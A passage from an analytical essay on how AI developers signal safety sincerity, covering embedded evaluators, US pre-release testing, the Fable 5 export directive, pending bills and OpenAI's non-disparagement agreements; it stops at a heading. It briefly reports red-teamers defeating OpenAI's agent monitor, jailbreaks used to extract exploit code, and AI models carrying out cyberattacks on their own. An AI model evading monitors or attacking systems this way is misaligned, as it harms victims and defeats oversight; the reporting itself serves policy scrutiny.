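When Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, he compared them with the government supervisors who work alongside employees at some banks. Gyges called this comparison "a malicious lie" because bank supervisors work for the government and have legal authority.

US law lets a federal examiner investigate all the affairs of a national bank and question its officers under oath. Anyone who corruptly obstructs an examination can go to prison for up to five years. The regulator can order a bank to stop an unsafe practice and fine it for refusing. Banks pay for their own supervision, but the regulator sets the fees, and banks cannot dismiss an examiner who writes a harsh report.

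METR can publish its findings, which is an advantage over bank examiners, who must keep most of theirs secret. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. Supervisors had found many of the bank's weaknesses but had not made it fix them quickly enough, and its depositors did not know about the findings. Publishing findings lets outsiders act when a supervisor is too slow, though in banking it can also start a run.

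Anthropic could respond to an unwelcome report by withdrawing METR's access. If METR announced that it had lost access, many people would suspect that Anthropic had something to hide. In the small model, that loss of trust is *a*, the penalty for rewriting a promise. The penalty might be small if Anthropic had an innocent explanation, such as a decision to rely on a different evaluator. METR also could not investigate any problems that arose after it lost access.

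Something similar already happened on a small scale when Anthropic dropped a planned check midway through METR's work on the November report. The check would have examined how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, and could have tested whether the company was devoting as much to safety as its public statements suggest. METR disclosed the cancellation, so the public knows that nobody outside the company completed the check, but not what it would have found.

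A contract could make it harder for a developer to withdraw access. It might guarantee METR 90 days' notice, continued access during that time and the right to publish a final report. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei has since gone further and made embedded evaluators with employee-like access one of his five principles for AI legislation. A law could stop a developer from ending access altogether. It would also need to specify who chooses the evaluators, or a developer could comply by replacing a critical one with a friendlier one.

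### OpenAI and other developers

Sam Altman pledged on September 12 that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which called for outside evaluators, but did not mention the pledge.

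| Subject | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people |
| Duration | Anthropic committed to "ongoing" access | Four months |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team | At first, selected models and training data, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| What the company can redact | Any non-public information, in the November report | It may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
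| What the evaluator can say about redactions | Whether there were any, and whether its findings depended on them | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |

Apollo's redaction terms are better in one respect, because they explicitly rule out hiding a finding merely because it looks bad. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning. If the engineer has no documents and OpenAI refuses to confirm this, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limited Apollo's conclusions, but it cannot report the warning.

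METR will look for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities within agreed limits. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this arrangement looked much like contract work.

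METR had already published criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. On October 22, it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

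Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI do not appear to have accepted similar terms. Google and Meta, but not xAI, joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a more limited pilot, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The four companies let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review private evidence about their control of AI agents. Each company decided which of its non-public evidence METR could disclose, but none had editorial control over the report, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

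## Government access to models before release

METR can publish its view of Anthropic's models but cannot block their release. A government that tests a model before release may have no more power than METR, or it may be able to stop the release. In the United States, it has become hard to tell which is the case. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the Trump administration's arrangements as a de facto licensing system. In October, the public still did not know which models the government's testing framework covered, who had access to the framework, or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with other governments.

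Pre-deployment access means giving a government or other outsider access to a model before its release. A developer can let officials test a model without waiting for the results, or wait for the results without agreeing to be bound by them. Testing alone takes some staff time and reduces secrecy. Waiting can be expensive. In the earlier example of a model worth $14 billion to OpenAI, a 30-day wait costs about $115 million. But in the small formal model, this cost only adds to *e*, which sincere and insincere developers both bear. The developer faces a veto only if officials can hold the model back, and an insincere developer loses more from a veto.

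### The agreements of 2024

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not cover other frontier developers.

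Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also tests models that companies share voluntarily. The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it in October 2024, and published their results the following month. Known techniques for bypassing the model's built-in safeguards (jailbreaks) succeeded in most of the US tests of those safeguards. Other companies' models had similar weaknesses, so Anthropic was not unusually careless in releasing this one. But the institutes' access evidently did not depend on Anthropic fixing what they found.

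The US institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. By November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to the Congressional Research Service, the focus of federal policy shifted over the same period from the safety of AI systems themselves towards security threats such as cyberattacks.

### The executive order of June 2026

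President Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI on May 21, 2026. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as unwilling to do anything that would "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI. A draft had asked for access to models up to 90 days before release. The order he signed on June 2, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), reduced this to 30. It told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days, which would work as follows:

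1. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be at cyber operations to count as a "covered frontier model", using classified tests.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as banks and utilities can strengthen their defences early.

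The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer could offer one day and still take part. The period ends when the model is released to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. The order does not require officials to finish testing by a deadline or developers to act on the results. Only cyber capabilities determine whether a model is covered, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon might not be.

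The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for releasing AI models. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under existing laws, so officials could block a model under a different law without violating the order. A developer could not enforce the disclaimer in court, because a third clause prevents anyone from using the order to sue the government.

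### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defence. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order also covered foreign nationals in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

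Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

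Anthropic obeyed the directive but argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company supported a government power to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent process set out in law. It also pointed out that the US government and the UK institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. This early access had evidently not settled whether the government would accept the release.

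Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that the decision was based on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reported that when members asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. But according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI may have formed this view only after the order, or officials may have worried about what would happen if even strong safeguards failed. Without a published assessment, outsiders cannot tell whether the order followed from the test results.

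On June 26, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he cited "significant progress" and a commitment by Anthropic to work with the government on standards and releases. The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The model returned with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. This is the best-documented case of a government changing the terms of a frontier model's release, but the evidence came from another company after the model was on sale. In 2025, OpenAI reported that it had fixed two security flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT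 Agent, which the public was already using. Neither case shows that a government test before release can delay a launch.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company it needs a licence for particular exports because they might help military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has often sent private letters of this kind about chip sales to China. None had been nearly as broad as the one to Anthropic.

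It is doubtful that either power covers a chatbot. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. The military-intelligence rule also applies only to specific countries, whereas Lutnick's order covered foreign nationals from every country.

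The department's best argument may be that a competitor can distill a model by training its own on a huge number of the model's answers. If users can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access is a little like handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

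Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Because the government withdrew the controls a week later, the courts may never decide whether it had the power to impose them. This uncertainty helps the government, since a threat can work even if its legal basis is weak. In the $14 billion example, a 13-day delay costs OpenAI about $50 million and a six-month delay costs about $700 million, so even a developer certain to win in court after six months would lose less by accepting the 13-day delay.

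### GPT-5.6

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached the public after a wait of that length. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company had been previewing the model with officials for a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to limit access to about 20 partners and approve each one. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributed the request to limit the release to two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology policy. Quartz (2026) reported that the administration wanted to test the security of new models before they became widely available.

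The limited preview began on June 26. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users and developers. The government approved a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described the model as the first US frontier model to clear such a process.

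OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's situation. According to The Information, Sam Altman told staff that complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. But Tom's Hardware reported that Lutnick had phoned Altman to warn him against releasing it publicly without approval. If so, OpenAI agreed to the request two weeks after seeing what Lutnick had done to its main competitor. Kessler made the threat explicit in July when he told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate voluntarily.

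### What developers have agreed to

When the government lifted its controls on June 30, Anthropic promised to let officials test its most capable new models and their safeguards, with help from its staff and a large allocation of computing power. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks. The administration completed its framework in August but has not published it, so the last column of the table is based on the June order.

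| | US agreements of 2024 | UK institute | Anthropic's commitments of June 2026 | Framework of August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Before and after release | Before release in some cases, including Fable 5 | Before broad release, with no minimum period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Depth of access | Major new models | Models and their safeguards | Models and safeguards, with staff and computing power to help testers | Covered models, with protections for confidential information; details secret |
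| Publication | No provision for public transparency, though some results have appeared | Some results | No promise to publish test results | The framework itself is secret |
| Right to withdraw | No public terms | No public terms | Not mentioned | Participation is voluntary, but Commerce has threatened to use other powers |

The public terms of these arrangements do not require a developer to wait for the government's answer or obey it. Anthropic promised the government early access, but did not promise to delay a release if testing took longer than expected. However, the Commerce Department has already shown that it can require developers both to wait and to obey.

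### What access signals

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a developer is sincere. If the developer then grants access, how much the observer learns depends on what would have happened if it had refused.

| Circumstances | Chance a sincere developer grants access | Chance an insincere one does | Observer's new estimate that it is sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can refuse without penalty | 90% | 30% | 75% |
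| It faces a serious threat | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Either is equally likely, and the observer cannot tell which | 94.5% | 62.5% | 60% |

A secret threat also harms sincere developers, because outsiders give them less credit for cooperating. OpenAI may have been willing to limit GPT-5.6, but after the reports of Lutnick's call, outsiders can't be sure. They also can't be sure how willingly Anthropic made its new commitments, which it announced on the day the controls ended, four days after the government had cited its willingness to cooperate.

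The 2024 agreements are better evidence, since neither company then had reason to expect an export ban if it refused. But an insincere developer might also have signed them to win goodwill or government contracts, knowing it could release its models whatever the testers found. If 70% of insincere developers would have signed, the observer's estimate rises only to about 56%. A developer would reveal more if, before anyone threatened it, it promised to wait for a test result before releasing a model or to let the testers publish their findings.

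Continued access for the UK institute could also be informative, because Britain has much less power over American companies. But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the June order to Anthropic cut off foreign governments along with everyone else. If the secret framework restricts sharing with other countries, as Conner feared, a developer may be unable to give the UK institute access even if it wants to.

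### A secret framework

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not released the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain it. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) described the group's concern that secrecy could hide manipulation and corruption. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found that they revealed very little. In November, the administration refused to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

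Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing the cyber tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But the government could keep the tests classified and still publish who makes the decision, how long it can take and how a company can appeal. Unless those rules are public, a developer cannot prove that it followed them, and outsiders cannot tell whether an approval was based on test results or on the developer's relationship with the White House.

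Conner warned of political misuse in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. A president could hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which his family had invested, or choose his own party as a "trusted partner" and exclude the opposition. Officials could also secretly demand changes to a model's output on politics. These cases are hypothetical, but the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had designated a supply-chain risk in February. Conner accepted that the June action might still have been legitimate. The restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later are weak evidence that Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was not the only reason for the June action.

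Ordinary safeguards against misuse were largely absent. Kessler told Congress that his bureau had not consulted other departments before the letter to Anthropic and was not required to. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) had already criticised the June executive order for relying on broad executive discretion and avoiding normal rulemaking. The independence of the testing centre, CAISSI, is also in doubt. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, supposedly an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

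A government may also want a model released quickly so that it can use the model itself. Three days after the June order, Trump told national security agencies to work with companies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. By early August, federal agencies could use GPT-5.6 through ChatGPT Enterprise. *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (Kelley, 2026) noted that one of the models had taken part in an autonomous cyberattack only weeks earlier. An official who expects a model to strengthen the country's defences, or fears that China will soon have something similar, has a reason to approve it despite a worrying test result. The same official may be quick to restrict a model that seems useful to foreign hackers. Neither decision would necessarily reveal much about risks that matter less to national security agencies, such as a model acting against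 its developer's intentions.

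## Laws that let a regulator block a release, and developers' support for them

When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June, it relied on export rules that may not cover chatbots. A law could explicitly give a regulator the power to block a release, and could set rules on evidence and appeals. Several developers have asked for more regulation, but a developer that asks for a law keeps its discretion until the law passes.

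### What the European Commission can do

The European Union's AI Act already gives a regulator the power to block the release of a general-purpose model. The Act places extra duties on developers of models that pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. They do not need approval before a release, and the Act largely leaves out models that a company uses only internally.

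The Commission, the EU's executive body, can demand documents, evaluate a model through direct access to it or its source code, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also negotiate first, and if the developer offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding, so that the developer can no longer change it alone.

The Commission can fine a developer that defies it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In the small model, the insincere developer stood to gain $2 billion from a forbidden release, but an EU order covers only the EU market. If that market accounts for a quarter of the gain, or $500 million, the maximum fine exceeds the gain only for companies with a turnover above about $17 billion, so a smaller developer might prefer to pay the fine.

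These developers have had legal duties since August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since August 2, 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission would normally request information, evaluate a model and talk to its developer before ordering a withdrawal, so four months is too short to show how willing it is to order one.

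### Three proposals in Congress

On July 23, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, based on a 269-page draft released seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined it.

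Two more proposals followed in early December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three but does not cover every point, so some cells in this table are blank.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
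|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary, alongside a new regulator |
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Approval before release | No licensing | Required | Testing comes first, and the Secretary can then block the model |
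| Grounds for blocking | The model is dangerous | The model is dangerous or lacks approval | The model seems unacceptably dangerous |
| Binding federal safety standards | None | | Yes |
| Internal use | | | Evaluators test models before internal use too |
| Start date | | | Emergency halts almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

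If the regulator were too short-staffed to examine a model, FRONTIER would let the release go ahead, while MONITOR would hold it back. Under MONITOR, companies would then press the regulator to approve models quickly, as Boeing pressed the FAA.

Only the SAFE AI draft clearly covers the kind of internal research model that attacked Hugging Face. It would also let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast a developer's models improve and require meaningful human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this amounts to a power to ban fully automated AI research. The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) adds that there would be civil penalties, and describes the emergency power as one for "serious and immediate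 danger".

The 18-month wait is a serious weakness. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act in March 2027, most of it would not apply until September 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI systems might be able to improve themselves without human help in 2027.

### What Anthropic asked for and what it drafted

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that the government should regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing-power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism. He wrote that Anthropic intended to back its policy proposals with substantial funding,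 as a first step to "signal our seriousness".

On October 16, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing privately to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department.

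To block the model, the department would then have to petition a federal court, which would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. The judge would have to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft did not also tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

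Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to show that a model was dangerous, whereas an aircraft manufacturer has to show the FAA that its aircraft is safe. The difference is greatest in what Karnofsky called the grey zone, where nobody can show that a model is safe or that it is dangerous. For example, if Anthropic had not activated its ASL-3 safeguards in 2025, the government would have struggled to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent.

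The draft was also weaker on evaluators than Amodei's suggestion in June, which was to use either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorised and inspected. The draft let evaluators certify themselves and gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for them or for safe models. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result, but this is a weak protection because an evaluator could still lose the client after a harsh report, as auditors could in Gujarat.

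Anthropic's draft would have overridden three state laws that the company had helped pass: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators also wanted to combine a power to block models with an override of state laws. But Anthropic's draft went further than the original FRONTIER Act by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought the draft would probably make a court order against a frontier model even harder to get. Hashim did find that it improved on FRONTIER in some ways, including its provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

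Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put ideas the company had already published into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted in law. He conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Mowshowitz (2026) disagreed in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, arguing that a company that circulates a bill is showing lawmakers what it is asking for, so the draft suggested that Anthropic would be content with weak rules.

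Anthropic had a legitimate reason to want a court involved, because the Commerce Department had cut off its models in June without publishing an assessment. But a law could guard against arbitrary decisions in other ways, for example by letting a regulator hold a model back for 30 days and then requiring it to justify any longer delay to a judge. Anthropic had also resisted early intervention before its dispute with the department. In 2024, it asked California's legislators to narrow the state's power under SB 1047 to sue a developer before any disaster had happened.

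By the end of November, Amodei had moved closer to the critics. He proposed that legislation include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace frontier development. Mowshowitz quotes his view that a federal law should be "primarily" a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it should not protect a company from liability. This contradicts the draft's treatment of state laws. Amodei may have changed his mind, or the criticism may have made the old position too damaging to keep. New bill text would show whether Anthropic has also changed its position on who must prove what.

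### What support for a law reveals

A developer that supports a law bears the cost only if the law passes. Suppose that in the small model, endorsing a law with a certain veto earned a developer the full $100 million of trust, and that the law would cost an insincere developer $620 million if it passed. The insincere developer would still endorse the law unless its support raised the chance of passage by more than about 16 percentage points.

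Few companies have that much influence over Congress. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that President Trump remained opposed to regulation and that there was little consensus among legislators. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both houses in January, which should help, but to pass a law they would need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto.

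Outsiders should therefore give a developer much less credit for endorsing a law than for binding itself. A small reward can still distinguish a sincere developer from an insincere one. If the trust gained from an endorsement were worth only $10 million, the insincere developer would stay silent once its support raised the law's chance of passing by two percentage points.

A law also binds competitors. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the biggest AI companies' "clamoring for regulation" and argued that only legislation could require all of them to have independent monitors. But because a law restricts competitors too, a company's support for it reveals less about the company's intentions. In the earlier example of two developers, a law that made both pause would raise A's payoff from 1 to 3, so A would benefit even if it cared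 only about profit. In the small model, suppose that delaying competitors too halved the insincere developer's loss from a blocked release. That developer would then stay silent only if its support raised the chance of passage by at least 31 percentage points, instead of 16. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is far shorter than the one Amodei wants for the whole industry, so the company seems willing to accept a much longer wait if its competitors must do the same.

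Opposition to a bill may therefore be stronger evidence about a developer's sincerity than support is. A developer that says it would slow down if others did has little reason to fight a law that would make the others slow down. Suppose 90% of sincere developers and 60% of insincere ones would support a well-drafted bill. An observer who initially thinks a developer is 50% likely to be sincere should raise that estimate to only 60% if the developer supports the bill, but lower it to 20% if the developer opposes it. A badly drafted bill is a poor test because even people who want regulation may oppose it, as Bullock did with the first version of FRONTIER's text.

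A large company might also welcome a law that burdens smaller ones. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, but 20% for one that takes in $100 million. Legislators can reduce this advantage by exempting small developers. With a threshold of $500 million in revenue, like the one in SB 53, the $20 million would be at most 4% of a covered company's revenue.

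A developer that helps pass a strong law gives up discretion more permanently than one that makes a private promise. Anthropic's board can rewrite the Responsible Scaling Policy, while repealing a federal law takes an act of Congress. A weak law is just as hard to replace. Under Anthropic's October draft, state laws would no longer have applied and the Commerce Department could not have set standards, so only Congress could have made the rules stricter.

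### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI has changed its position several times. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the company once openly advocated licensing powerful frontier models. In 2024, it opposed SB 1047, arguing that regulation should be federal. It later reversed its opposition to SB 53. In December 2026, Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future".

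A federal blueprint that appears to be OpenAI's goes into more detail. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) warned that one of the blueprint's central requirements would be effective only if the government's testing centre had enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The blueprint also supports liability for severe harms, without a blanket exemption for companies that follow the rules. The institute thought this liability would give the other obligations consequences, but noted that the blueprint states it only as a single principle. Endorsing such a principle commits a company to little, because its liability would depend on a legal standard that nobody has written yet.

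Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed Europe's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. Meta refused, but the Commission can withdraw Meta's models even though it didn't sign, so the refusal is better evidence of Meta's attitude to the rules than of how far they bind it.

Political spending gives a different view of these companies. In 2025, Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict state AI laws. Brockman is OpenAI's president, but he gave his own money, so the donation is only indirect evidence of the company's position. Meta set up its own political funds that year. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. That gift is a sunk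 cost and makes regulation slightly more likely, so an insincere developer would have two reasons not to copy it.

### Tests of a developer's support

Outsiders can ask developers whether they support specific provisions of the three proposals. In September, ARI (2026), an advocacy group for responsible AI, and more than a dozen other organisations gave the Senate their minimum terms: binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and no weakening of strong state laws. The revised FRONTIER Act lacks the binding standards, while the SAFE AI draft appears to meet all three terms. A developer would therefore reveal more about its commitment to safety by endorsing the SAFE AI draft, particularly its limits on internal use and on the speed of progress, than by endorsing the FRONTIER Act or regulation in general.

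Developers could also publish the amendments they request. The public was able to compare Amodei's essay with Anthropic's draft bill only because somebody leaked the draft. A company that praises a bill in public can privately ask legislators to raise the standard of proof or narrow a definition, and either change could make the regulator's veto almost useless.

Companies must disclose in quarterly federal lobbying reports how much they spend and which bills they lobby on, but not whether they support those bills. A company that reports lobbying on the MONITOR Act might be trying to pass it, weaken it or defeat it. Its spending is easier to interpret if it also publishes its position and proposed amendments.

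Support also costs a developer more as a bill gets closer to passing. If the SAFE AI Act were one vote short in the Senate and Trump had agreed to sign it, a large developer's endorsement might raise its chance of becoming law by 20 percentage points. In the small model, that is enough to deter the insincere developer from endorsing the bill if the law would cost it $620 million. It would not be deterred if its loss from a blocked release were halved because the law also bound its competitors.

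## Releasing employees from promises not to criticise the company

A developer's current and former employees know things that its published policies leave out, such as whether managers overrode the safety team or launched a model before testers had finished. Some cannot talk about these things because they have signed non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts not to criticise the company. A developer that releases people from these agreements gives up some control over what the public hears. The release can signal a commitment to safety because it would do more harm to a developer whose employees have something damaging to report.

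Suppose two developers each have 100 former employees who signed agreements not to criticise the company. Two of the careful developer's former employees know something damaging, compared with 20 of the careless developer's. Each of these people has a 2% chance of speaking out under the agreement and a 25% chance without it, and each revelation costs the company $50 million. Releasing everyone then costs the careful developer about $23 million on average and the careless one $230 million. If outsiders' trust is worth $100 million, as in the small model, only the careful developer will release them. But if other worries keep people quiet, so that they have only a 10% chance of speaking out even without the agreement, the careless developer's average cost falls to $80 million and it will release them too.

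Former employees cannot block a model's release. But to keep them all quiet, a developer must win over every one, whereas it can control a five-member board by winning over three members.

### How OpenAI's exit papers worked

OpenAI used these agreements for years before the public heard of them. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, revealed them in the online magazine Vox in May 2024, days after Sutskever and Leike left the company. OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity, which vests (becomes the employee's own) after they have worked for a certain time. People who leave a company normally keep their vested equity, but at OpenAI they could lose it:

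1. Employment papers required anyone who left to sign a "general release" in order to keep vested equity. Most people understand this phrase to mean giving up the right to sue, so new employees had little reason to worry about it.
2. On leaving, they received the release itself. It also made them promise never to criticise OpenAI, not to recruit its staff, and to keep the agreement secret.
3. OpenAI gave them 60 days to sign. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the termination papers expired after only seven.
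4. If they refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, they could lose all their vested equity. Piper thought this was likely to be worth millions of dollars.
5. OpenAI could also shut former employees out of the organised sales where they could turn their equity into cash.

The secrecy clause barred former employees from acknowledging that the agreement existed. An outsider who heard no complaints from a former employee therefore could not tell whether that person was content or had signed away the right to criticise OpenAI. People considering a job there could not learn about the terms from those who had left.

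The promise lasted for life. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post that tracked which former employees said they were free to speak, anyone who signed also became personally liable, without limit, for any financial or reputational harm they later caused. OpenAI was valued at more than $80 billion in early 2024, so criticism that lowered its valuation by 0.1% could in theory have led to a claim for $80 million.

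A court might have refused to enforce these terms. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual", Business Insider reported. Contract law also generally stops one side from adding new terms without giving something in return. But a former employee who wanted to test these arguments would have had to hire lawyers and risk most of their savings.

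### Kokotajlo's refusal

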